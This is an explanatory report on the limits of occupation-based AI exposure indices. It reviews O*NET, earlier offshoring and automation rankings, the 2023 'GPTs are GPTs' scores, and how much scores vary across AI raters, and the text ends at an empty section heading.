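# Limits of occupation-based exposure indices for forecasting the labor effects of AI agents

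## How a list of tasks becomes a forecast about jobs

An occupational exposure index gives each occupation a score that estimates how far artificial intelligence (AI) could do or speed up its work. An occupation is a category of job in an official classification such as the US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The descriptions of work usually come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations by their tasks, activities, skills and abilities. The OECD, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the IMF and the World Economic Forum all use such measures to describe which workers AI may affect (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026).

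The people who build exposure indices mostly don't intend them as job forecasts. Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure is only a signal of where the technology could plausibly apply, not displacement, adoption or a wage forecast. But most users want to know about jobs, and someone who sees a high score in a newspaper or career guide will probably take it as a forecast of fewer jobs. A good deal has to happen before the exposure of an occupation's tasks leads to a change in employment.

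### The O*NET database

O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them. Its basic unit is the task, a statement of something workers in an occupation do. For a pediatrician, examining a patient and writing up the record would be separate tasks. The current *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 tasks, about twenty per occupation, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. The rest are "supplemental".

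Few of these task statements are worded the same as one listed for another occupation, so comparing occupations requires broader categories. O*NET groups the tasks into 2,087 detailed work activities, which it groups into 332 intermediate activities and then 41 generalized ones. A detailed activity can cover tasks from many occupations, and a task can fall under more than one activity, so the file connecting them has 24,087 links. O*NET also rates 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness, for 910 occupations. Some indices score these abilities instead of tasks.

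The Labor Department pays for O*NET through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce, and much of the information comes from questionnaires. Survey staff sample workplaces, then workers within them. Where workers are hard to find, the staff turn to experts with at least five years in the occupation as workers, trainers or supervisors. The samples are small. Staff aim for 20 completed responses to each questionnaire and consider stopping once they can count on 15. They have had to approach more workplaces because response rates are falling.

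Although O*NET releases a new version of its database every quarter, workers and experts provide new data on each occupation much less often. O*NET's update summary counts all 923 occupations as updated in every year from 2022 to 2025, but that count includes partial updates from job postings, web research and machine learning. Its publication schedule shows that about 100 occupations a year received new data from workers and experts between 2003 and 2024. At that pace, covering every occupation takes about nine years. The U.S. Department of Labor elsewhere gives a figure of about 200 a year, which would shorten that to under five years.

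O*NET's rules for adding and dropping tasks tie its list to what a fair number of employed people already do. New tasks can enter when workers or experts write them in on the questionnaire, as Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025) describe in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*. O*NET drops tasks when too few respondents find them relevant. With release 29.0, in August 2024, it raised that threshold from 10% to 25%, which affected 466 statements in 228 occupations beyond the 80 then due for new ratings. In June 2026, in *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools*, the Labor Department asked the public how to improve O*NET's timeliness and granularity.

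Researchers use O\*NET anyway, because nothing else is as detailed. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 core studies and found that 16 used O\*NET.

### From task scores to an occupation's score

Most indices use the same arithmetic:

$$E(o) = \sum_{i} w_i \, e_i$$

Here $o$ is the occupation and $i$ runs over its tasks. Each task has an exposure score $e_i$, usually between 0 and 1, and a weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1. The result is an average exposure score, although people often misquote it as the share of the occupation that AI will automate.

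A job's exposure score depends on how researchers choose to score its tasks and how they weight them. A clinic job might have three tasks: writing up records, which AI could speed up a lot (score 1); advising patients, where AI could help with the right software (0.5); and physical examinations, where it could not help (0). With equal weights, the job scores 0.5. If examinations fill 60% of the working day and the other two tasks 20% each, weighting by time gives 0.3. Real indices also weight tasks differently. The most widely used scores, which date from 2023, weight tasks by whether they are core or supplemental. Mouchel and colleagues use shares of working time, estimated from O*NET's questions about how often workers do each task. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude estimate the time.

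Methods for scoring tasks vary even more. Some scores come from experts, workers or an AI model judging whether AI could, for example, halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Others come from the overlap in wording between patents and tasks. These scores measure theoretical exposure because they are made without observing anyone use AI. Observed exposure comes from records of what people ask AI systems to do, which researchers match to O*NET tasks.

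The 0.5 in the clinic example comes from the 2023 rubric, which gives a task half credit if AI could speed it up only with additional software. Mouchel and colleagues found that this number accounts for most of the difference between their index and the 2023 scores. Their calibrated version yields fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when such tasks get half credit, but more when only direct exposure counts. They conclude that no data can settle how much credit is right, because that depends on how much unrealized potential ought to count as exposure today.

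Putka and colleagues come from industrial psychology, a field that has analyzed jobs for about a century. They argue that a narrow focus on tasks may overstate AI's effect on occupations, because workers also help colleagues and adapt when plans change, and a task score captures little of that. Their report proposes up to 16 official indices that would account for such behavior.

Researchers average task scores up to occupations mostly for a practical reason, even though the average hides a lot. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that employment data are easier to get for occupations and industries than for tasks or skills.

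### From exposure to employment

Even if an index measured exactly what AI can do, employers would still have to adopt the systems, and adoption depends on cost, law and trust as well as capability. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that exposure measures contain no information about relative wages, so a task can score high even where labor is too cheap for automation to be worthwhile. A forecast also depends on how much time AI saves in practice. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts productivity gains at 20–60% in controlled trials but 15–30% in field experiments.

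Saved time lowers the cost of making a product, and competition may or may not force employers to pass the saving on to customers. If prices fall, customers may buy a little more or a lot more. Employers can move workers to tasks that AI does not do or lay them off, and those laid off may spend months finding other work. Over a longer period, people take on tasks that did not exist before.

The standard way to add these steps up comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which goes either to workers or to machines. Total pay then equals the value of what the economy produces times the share of it that goes to workers:

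$$\text{wage bill} = \text{value added} \times \text{labor share}$$

When machines take over a task, the labor share falls, which is called the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so people buy more of the product or have money left for other things, and demand rises for workers in the tasks they still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect, and it works through value added. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks in which people have the advantage raise the labor share again. Together, the three effects can raise or lower labor demand. Workers do worst when the machine is only slightly cheaper than they were, because they lose the task and the economy gains almost nothing.

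An exposure index provides information only about the displacement effect, and only about part of it. Theoretical exposure measures only capability. Observed exposure partly measures adoption, but only on the platforms whose records researchers have. Neither measures prices, demand or the reassignment of workers. As for reinstatement, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

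Exposure scores usually combine automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, with augmentation, in which it helps a person do the task, so they don't quite measure displacement. Both can halve the time a task takes. The economist Jed Kolko made the same point in an interview with EconoFact (2026), saying that exposure can be bad news for a worker whose task AI automates and good news for one whom it makes more productive.

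General pediatricians show how much room this leaves. The 2023 scores give them an exposure of 48%, which Mouchel and colleagues cite as an example of a figure that may be too high. Take it at face value, though, and suppose that it means 48% of a pediatrician's hours go to tasks that AI can do in half the time. A visit then needs 24% fewer hours. Suppose also that every practice adopts the technology, that the doctor's time is the only cost and that the price of a visit falls by the same 24%. What happens to employment now depends on the price elasticity of demand, written $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If $s$ is the fraction of time saved, total hours of work change by a factor of

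$$(1-s)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, families book about 15% more visits, but each visit is shorter, so hours of work fall by about 13%. With an elasticity of 1.5, visits rise by about half and hours of work rise by about 15%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, hours of work stay the same. The exposure score is 48% in all three cases.

Real pediatrics is more complicated, which makes the score even less informative. Many parents pay through insurance and would hardly notice a lower price, and cheaper visits don't increase the number of children. This suggests low elasticity and fewer hours. But practices could also keep their prices and give each child more time, which would leave employment unchanged. The economist Imas concludes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that even full automation of a task can lead to more hiring and higher pay in an occupation,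 or to layoffs, and that the elasticity of demand is one of the main factors that determine which.

The average also doesn't show which tasks remain. If AI takes over one task completely, workers can spend the freed hours on the others, but they have less work to move to if it saves a little time on every task. Pay depends on how hard the remaining work is. When AI handles the easy parts of a job, workers who can do the hard parts may earn more, but when it handles the expert parts, more people qualify and wages can fall. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson suggesting that the expertise required by the remaining tasks may predict wages and employment better than the automated tasks do.

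### What changes with agents

A chatbot answers a request, and the worker reads the answer, corrects it and moves it to where it is needed. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human input between them, using tools such as a browser or a file system. For example, a chatbot asked for a referral letter drafts the text, while an agent with the right access could also find the patient's record, send the letter and book the appointment.

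The task scores in an exposure index depend on which AI system the raters have in mind. Mouchel and colleagues used seven AI models as raters and had them assume a system that can plan, browse the public web and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own access rights, but has no links to a company's internal systems or any physical equipment. Changing that assumption changes the scores, even though the tasks stay the same. Kolko's complaint about timing also matters more here, since research appearing now may rely on exposure scores from well before it and so describe an earlier state of AI.

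The question raters answer, whether a task could take half as long, also fits agents less well. It suits a worker who still does the task with help, but it does not distinguish that case from one where an agent does the whole task. Agents can also carry work across several tasks, so adding up separate task scores may miss time saved in the handoffs between them.

Whether exposure indices can help forecast the effects of agents depends on three things. The first is whether the scores measure what their makers claim, so that different raters, and records of actual use, roughly agree about what AI can do. The second is whether employment in high-scoring occupations later changes differently from employment elsewhere. The third is what the indices leave out. The omissions include kinds of human job or task that did not exist when the list was drawn up. They also include work that agents do and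 that no person had been employed to do, because it was too costly, too large or had no purpose before there were agents. O*NET gathers its data by surveying people who do the work for a living, so it has nobody to survey about this second kind.

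## Earlier indices and how their predictions turned out

Well before today's chatbots, economists ranked occupations by how vulnerable they looked to new technology. Two of these rankings are old enough to check against later employment: a 2007 ranking of jobs that could move abroad and a 2013 ranking of jobs that computers could take over.

### Blinder's offshorability index

In the mid-2000s many Americans worried that cheap telecommunications would send office work to India and China. The economist Alan Blinder thought the risk depended less on skill than on whether the worker had to do the job in person. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) turned this idea into a score from 0 to 100 for 817 occupations, based on their O\*NET descriptions.

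Blinder and a research assistant asked up to three questions about each occupation. If the worker had to be near a particular place in the US, the job scored 25 or less and Blinder treated it as safe from offshoring. This group included 71% of all workers, among them taxi drivers, nurses and college professors. If the worker didn't have to be near a particular place or near colleagues, as with programmers and data entry keyers, the job scored 76 or more. Other jobs, such as factory work, scored 51 to 75 if the whole workplace could move abroad and 26 to 50 if it couldn't. Blinder and the assistant then chose the exact score by reading O\*NET's tasks and activities for the occupation. They gave financial analysts 76 and sales managers 26.

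The share of vulnerable jobs depended on Blinder's cutoff. Counting only scores above 50 gave 22.2% of US employment in 2004, and counting everything above 25 gave 29.0%, or about 38 million jobs. His best guess was 26–29%, looking "a decade or two" ahead.

Blinder acknowledged how much his scores relied on judgment. He hired a human resources professional to score the same occupations independently, and they agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all for 587 of 799 occupations. Among the 202 jobs both considered offshorable, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.38. A mechanical formula using five O\*NET ratings did worse, with a correlation of 0.16, and ranked telemarketers among the harder jobs to offshore.

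Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with Census Bureau data on job growth over the following decade and found no relationship across the 414 occupations he could match. The scores did predict working from home, which grew most in the occupations that Blinder had ranked as most offshorable. Blinder seems to have been right about which jobs people could do remotely, but his scores could not show whether employers would hire abroad for them.

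Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a company that sells remote work, so his employer had an interest in an optimistic reading. A flat relationship also doesn't prove that no jobs moved abroad, since growing demand at home could have hidden the losses. But a later survey-based study by Blinder and Krueger, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2013), also supports that reading. It found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of a layoff. The economists Massenkoff and McCrory, who have since built an AI exposure index, mention the offshoring case in their paper.

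In 2007, Blinder noticed that his scores had almost no correlation with the government's official job growth projections for 2004–2014, and suggested this was a reason for caution about the projections. Actual job growth turned out to have no relationship with his scores either.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The next widely quoted number came from *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine learning researcher at Oxford, who took part of their method from the offshoring studies. Human judges could understand a job description but might skew the scores toward their own beliefs, while mechanical rankings avoided that problem but produced absurd results. Frey and Osborne therefore used human judgment for a few occupations and a statistical model for the rest.

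With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming that enough data were available, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt surest about. They then picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work that they believed computers could not yet do well:

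- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces;
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of fine arts;
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

A classifier then estimated how the labels varied with the ratings:

$$P(\text{automatable} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(\mathbf{x})}}$$

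Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an occupation's nine ratings and $f$ is a function fitted to the 70 examples. The formula turns the value of $f$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process for $f$, which is flexible enough to let the effect of one rating depend on the others. They applied the fitted model to 702 occupations and called any with a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk". Those occupations accounted for 47% of US employment.

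They tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. About 89% of the time, it gave an occupation labelled automatable a higher probability of being automatable than one labelled not automatable. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong.

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) argue that some of Frey and Osborne's hand-assigned automation labels were wrong. For example, accountants and auditors were labelled 1 (automatable), even though their O\*NET tasks include interviewing workers and recommending changes to management. The labelling also assumed that enough data were available, but getting that information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk also depends heavily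 on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland get 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with 0.9.

They also found that employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others between 2013 and 2018, a difference small enough to be chance. The individual probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, which is unlikely to be chance, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

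The 2013 ranking pointed in the right direction, but a simpler scheme that economists had used since 2003 worked better. It sorts jobs by whether the work is routine or non-routine, and cognitive or manual. These groups explained about 8% of the variation. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while each of the other groups grew by 11–12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for the groups, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added nothing they could detect. One of the clearest misses was personal care aides, a high-risk occupation in which employment rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

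Five years is a short time to test a claim about "perhaps a decade or two", and the second decade runs until 2033. The comparison also covers a period when few employers could have automated whole occupations.

### Where the 9% came from

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) wrote the best-known reply to Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They objected that technology automates tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do neither group work nor face-to-face work. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, but only 4% do neither.

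Arntz and colleagues used an international survey that asks individual workers what they do on the job. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities varied with the tasks that American workers reported and with details such as education and income, then used the results to give each worker a separate probability. Only 9% of US workers had a probability of 70% or more, and the average share across 21 countries was also 9%.

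People often overstate this result by citing it as proof that the 47% was five times too high. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistakes in the 70 labels carried over. Coelli and Borland also think most of the drop came from the survey's coarse data, which sort workers into 39 occupation groups, rather than from real differences between people in the same occupation. Suppose a group contains one occupation at 95% and another at 25%, and the survey questions don't distinguish between them. Workers in both would be assigned a probability of around 60%, and none would count as high risk.

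The OECD later estimated that 14% of jobs had an automation risk above 70% and another 32% had a risk of 50–70%, as Frey and Osborne acknowledge in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*. Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not published enough data to show that variation within occupations explains the gap between its estimate and theirs. The 70% cut-off exaggerates the differences between these estimates, because a job at 69% is left out of the high-risk share.

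### How the ranking of exposed jobs reversed

Later researchers tried several ways of linking AI specifically to jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compare the main ones. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) used a survey to link AI applications to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. This approach became the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). Webb (2019) compared the text of patents and O\*NET tasks to produce separate scores for AI, software and robots. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had raters judge how suitable tasks were for machine learning.

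Two sets of scores, both based on surveys about what AI can do, gave opposite results. Frank and colleagues found that occupations with high machine-learning scores tended to see larger changes in required skills, while those with high Felten scores tended to see smaller ones.

The biggest change was in which workers looked exposed. Blinder had found almost no correlation between offshorability and either education or wages. Frey and Osborne found a strong negative correlation between an occupation's risk and both its pay and education. They expected computers to replace mainly low-skill, low-wage work, and they rated most jobs in management, education, science, the arts and the media as safe. The 2023 scores for language models reversed this pattern, with higher exposure for jobs that need more education.

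The reversal makes sense given what Frey and Osborne thought was hard. They argued that creative work would resist automation because people can't state their creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. Language models learn from many examples, so nobody has to state those values. They also pointed out that chat programs kept failing to pass as human in an annual competition. These were reasonable descriptions of the technology in 2013, but language models have since removed much of both obstacles for work done in text.

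A student who used the 2013 scores to choose a safe career could have ended up in one that the 2023 scores rate as highly exposed. Each index relies on beliefs about what will be difficult for machines, and a new kind of system can prove those beliefs wrong within a few years. Scoring jobs for exposure to AI agents today requires the same sort of guess.

### Testing the scores against unemployment

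Employment totals can hide job losses, because an occupation can grow while some of the people in it are being laid off. Frank and colleagues therefore used records from state unemployment offices, which show the last occupation of everyone receiving benefits. For each state, month and major occupation group from 2010 to 2020, they calculated

$$\text{unemployment risk} = \frac{\text{unemployed}}{\text{unemployed} + \text{employed}}$$

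In Nebraska, the share of employment in computing and mathematical jobs rose, and so did the unemployment risk of people in those jobs. Checks of Blinder's and Frey and Osborne's scores against employment data would not detect the increase in risk.

Frank and colleagues first compared the scores with each other. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another. Some pairs were negatively correlated, such as Webb's software score and an older measure of how much an occupation uses computers. The closest match was between two of Webb's own scores. Some disagreement is natural because the scores cover technologies from office software to robots, but it means that two studies of "exposed" workers may be about quite different people.

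They then measured how much of the variation in unemployment risk the scores could explain.

| What went into the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score alone | 0.1% |
| Arntz and colleagues' score alone (the best single score) | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state, month and year | 57.4% |
| All of the above together | 75.5% |

The combined model could give each score its own weight, including zero. Adding the scores to the controls explained an additional 18 percentage points of the variation. Frank and colleagues interpret this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, although they say they have not established cause and effect.

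There are good reasons to be more cautious. The data end in 2020, before language models were in wide use, yet one of the predictors is a language-model score. The researchers also applied each score to the whole decade, regardless of when it was published, so they did not test forecasting. The unemployment data cover only about twenty broad occupation groups. A dozen scores are enough to distinguish most of those groups, so they would pick up differences in unemployment between, say, construction and management, whatever caused them.

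In the fullest model, higher scores from Frey and Osborne, the machine-learning index and the language-model index all went with *lower* unemployment risk, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure predicted job loss. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this study that relying on a single score is fragile. The weak correlations support that conclusion, but they don't show that a combined score can forecast unemployment caused by AI.

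### Susceptibility or prediction?

Defenders of the older indices usually say that they measured susceptibility and never predicted job losses. Blinder wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move abroad. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and spoke of "some unspecified number of years". They also said they had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. It would be unfair to call Frey and Osborne wrong because half of American jobs have not disappeared.

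But Frey and Osborne did give rough dates. Both papers mention "a decade or two", and they wrote that readers could treat their probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon". Coelli and Borland's test allows for the disclaimer, because they didn't expect the scores to match actual job losses. They tested only whether the scores helped to explain why some occupations grew faster than others, and found that the scores added little to what economists could already explain.

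If the 47% describes only what is technically possible at some unspecified time, as this defense holds, no employment figures could support or contradict it. It would then be of little use to a government planning retraining or a student choosing a degree.

People still used the indices for these purposes, often with their makers' help. In *How many U.S. jobs might be offshorable?*, a set of slides published by the Chicago Fed, Blinder advised educating children for the jobs that would "still be here 20-30 years from now". Other researchers applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to Finland, Germany and the rest of Europe, and reported that 35% to more than 60% of jobs were at risk. Frey and Osborne's own school, the Oxford Martin School, called their result "a startling prediction about the future of work" in *Robot-proof* (2019), and Frey told the New Statesman that it was the most methodologically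 solid prediction available.

The critics had the same problem. Arntz and colleagues warned against equating jobs at risk with expected job losses, but their institute's press notice, ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, still said that the 9% of jobs at risk would be technically automatable within two decades.

In 2015 Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC on an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to a case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. Visitors chose their occupation and got an estimate based on the 2013 probabilities. The tool's name suggested a forecast of what would happen to their jobs, but the model behind the estimates left out wages, costs, law and public opinion.

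## The 2023 scores from "GPTs are GPTs"

Most research on language models and jobs relies on a single set of scores, which three researchers at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania released in March 2023. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) scored the 19,265 tasks then in O\*NET by whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could halve the time each one takes. In the title, GPT means both "generative pre-trained transformer", OpenAI's type of model, and "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine that spread through the whole economy. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could affect enough kinds of work to count as a general-purpose technology. They did not predict how soon employers would adopt the models or separate automation from augmentation.

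### The rubric

Raters used a written rubric that described OpenAI's most powerful language model as working only in text, taking about 2,000 words of input and having no knowledge of the past year. They imagined a worker of average skill who had this model, a laptop and any software that the task mentioned. A task counted as exposed if the model would at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. Quality counted as unchanged if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

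The rubric had four labels:

- E0 (no exposure): the model would not halve the time. Tasks that need a lot of personal interaction also went here, as did physical ones such as repairing a faulty product.
- E1 (direct exposure): the model would halve the time through an ordinary chat window. Examples include translating, writing code and summarizing a document of medium length.
- E2 (exposure through added software): the chat window might not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would be. Examples include searching a company's own files, looking up current facts and summarizing documents of more than 2,000 words.
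- E3 (exposure through images): the model would halve the time if it could also read and create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this label with E2 in all their analyses.

E2 covers tasks that software built on a language model might automate to very different degrees. Two of the rubric's own examples are booking a restaurant table and prescribing medication. Online services already automate booking, so the gain would come from software that lets a language model use those services, and it might do nearly all of the task. For medication, the model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, but a doctor would still have to decide, so the software might do only part of the work.

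The researchers called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. When they labelled some tasks themselves, they noticed that tasks tended to pass if an LLM, or software built on one, could do the core part or nearly all of the work. In practice, the threshold roughly measures whether AI could do most of a task.

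### People and GPT-4 as raters

The human raters labelled O\*NET's detailed work activities and only a subset of its 19,265 tasks. The researchers then applied each activity's label to the tasks under it. The four authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical work. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest, usually without seeing which occupations an activity belonged to. This caused some odd results, because one activity can cover very different jobs. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" includes both a casino cashier cashing a customer's check and an online merchant emailing a confirmation.

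An early version of GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a sample of human ratings, so the GPT-4 and human ratings are not fully independent.

GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same label to 65.6% of tasks. They agreed on whether a task was E1 for 80.8% of tasks, but each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so random labelling at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1. Even GPT-4's own labels matched only 76% of the time under two slightly different sets of instructions.

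Averaging over an occupation's tasks hides much of this disagreement, and "GPTs are GPTs" reports high agreement between people and GPT-4 at the occupation level. Individual task labels warrant less confidence, particularly about which tasks the model could speed up on its own.

### Three scores from one set of labels

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three scores, which differ only in how much credit they give to E2 tasks (including E3):

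$$\alpha = E1 \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2 \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

$E1$ and $E2$ are the weighted shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, its $\alpha$ is 0.3, because only the E1 tasks count. Its $\beta$ is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, and its $\zeta$ is $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$.

In the main scores, though, tasks that O\*NET classes as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. If the three E0 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other seven core, the same labels would give 0.35, 0.59 and 0.82.

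The researchers preferred $\beta$, as have most later users. Its half weight was meant to account for the extra investment needed to build new software, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A $\beta$ of 0.5 could describe an occupation in which a chatbot speeds up half the tasks and nothing helps with the others, or one in which every task would need software that nobody has built yet. Like many users, Frank and Javadian Sabet (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, treat the score as the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed, which is accurate only for $\alpha$ and $\zeta$. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of seven exposure measures, uses $\gamma$ instead of $\zeta$ for the full-weight score.

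### The headline results

The two most quoted findings are that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both use $\beta$, which gives half weight to tasks that are exposed only with extra software, so an occupation can reach the 10% mark if one task in five is of that kind and the rest are unexposed.

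The 19% depends heavily on the half weight given to added software. With the same human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed was 3% when "GPTs are GPTs" counted only direct exposure and 49% when it gave added software full credit.

Exposure rose with pay and education. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much preparation they need. In the human ratings, average $\beta$ rose from 0.06 in the lowest zone to 0.47 in the fourth, then fell to 0.43 in the highest, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Survey researchers, writers, and interpreters and translators were near the top, with scores above 0.8. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and professional athletes. Barbers scored surprisingly high, which "GPTs are GPTs" attributes to the scores ignoring how important each task is, so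 a barber's paperwork can count as much as cutting hair.

Human and GPT-4 ratings differed more at the extremes. When tasks that need added software count as fully exposed, 86 occupations, including accountants and journalists, are fully exposed under GPT-4's ratings, compared with 15 under the human ratings.

### The limits the researchers named

Eloundou and colleagues described most of the problems that later critics have raised. Their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of jobs, so they were judging work they had never done. GPT-4's labels changed with the wording and order of its instructions. The study covered only the US, and Eloundou and colleagues expected the scores to change as the technology did.

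The most serious doubt raised in "GPTs are GPTs" is whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks, because doing a job well may take skills that no task statement mentions. Some tasks also depend on others, and a single task can contain parts that AI can do and parts that it can't. According to the paper, its analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task breakdown turned out to describe people's work poorly.

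*GPTs are GPTs* presented the human ratings as its main results and said that neither they nor GPT-4's ratings should be treated as the truth for judging the other. Later studies have often used only GPT-4's. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's $\beta$ as its main measure and omits the human ratings. GPT-4's ratings have practical advantages, since they cover every task and pair each one with its occupation, but a good deal of labor research now depends on one model's judgments from early 2023.

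### The same rubric with newer models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much the scores depend on the model that assigns them. They applied the same rubric to a recent version of the O\*NET tasks using three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the three models, a 3.6-fold difference, compared with about 0.34 for GPT-4 in 2023. Agreement between the new models' labels ranged from 57% to 73%.

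GPT-4 and people had agreed at roughly this rate in 2023, so disagreement over individual tasks was not new. The new problem was the gap between the average scores of people and the newer models. In 2023 the averages were close, at 0.30 for people and 0.34 for GPT-4, perhaps partly because the researchers had tuned GPT-4's instructions toward human labels. Nobody had done that for the newer models.

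Scores for single occupations moved even more. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study from Yin's own university, Northwestern, reports that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another 51%. Better AI can't explain much of this spread, since the three newer models came out within a year of each other.

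Yin and colleagues then checked whether the choice of model would change the results of a typical employment study. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in outcomes over time between more and less affected groups, and defined those groups by their exposure scores. In data on individual workers, the estimated effect of exposure varied 2.4-fold depending on which model supplied the scores. In county data, it went from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive one too small to distinguish from zero.

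A fair reading of this result is that a researcher using one set of scores would report that AI had reduced employment, while a researcher using another would report no detectable effect. That discrepancy is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy on the answer. Summaries tend to make the result sound more dramatic. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that higher exposure predicted job losses under one model and job gains under another, but the second estimate is indistinguishable from zero, so it is weak evidence of gains.

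The errors in the scores are non-classical, meaning that they are related to other characteristics of the occupations, and they can push an estimate in either direction. Random errors would usually only pull it toward zero. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix physical and mental work. If one model rates supervisors high and another rates them low, a change in supervisors' employment that has another cause will look like an effect of AI in a study using one model's scores but not in a study using the other's.

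Yin and colleagues conclude that the approach is circular because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology. They also conclude that researchers can't update the scores just by having a new model apply the old rubric, and they recommend reporting results from several models.

Other evidence suggests that the rubric is at least part of the problem. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored the O\*NET tasks with a different rubric, about what AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and got much more consistent results. The three models it used, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced task scores with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 and similar average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. The models were also newer, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. Consistent scores could still be wrong, because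 models trained on much of the same text could share the same mistakes. But the results do show that AI models can score tasks without large disagreement.

### How much of the score is about AI?

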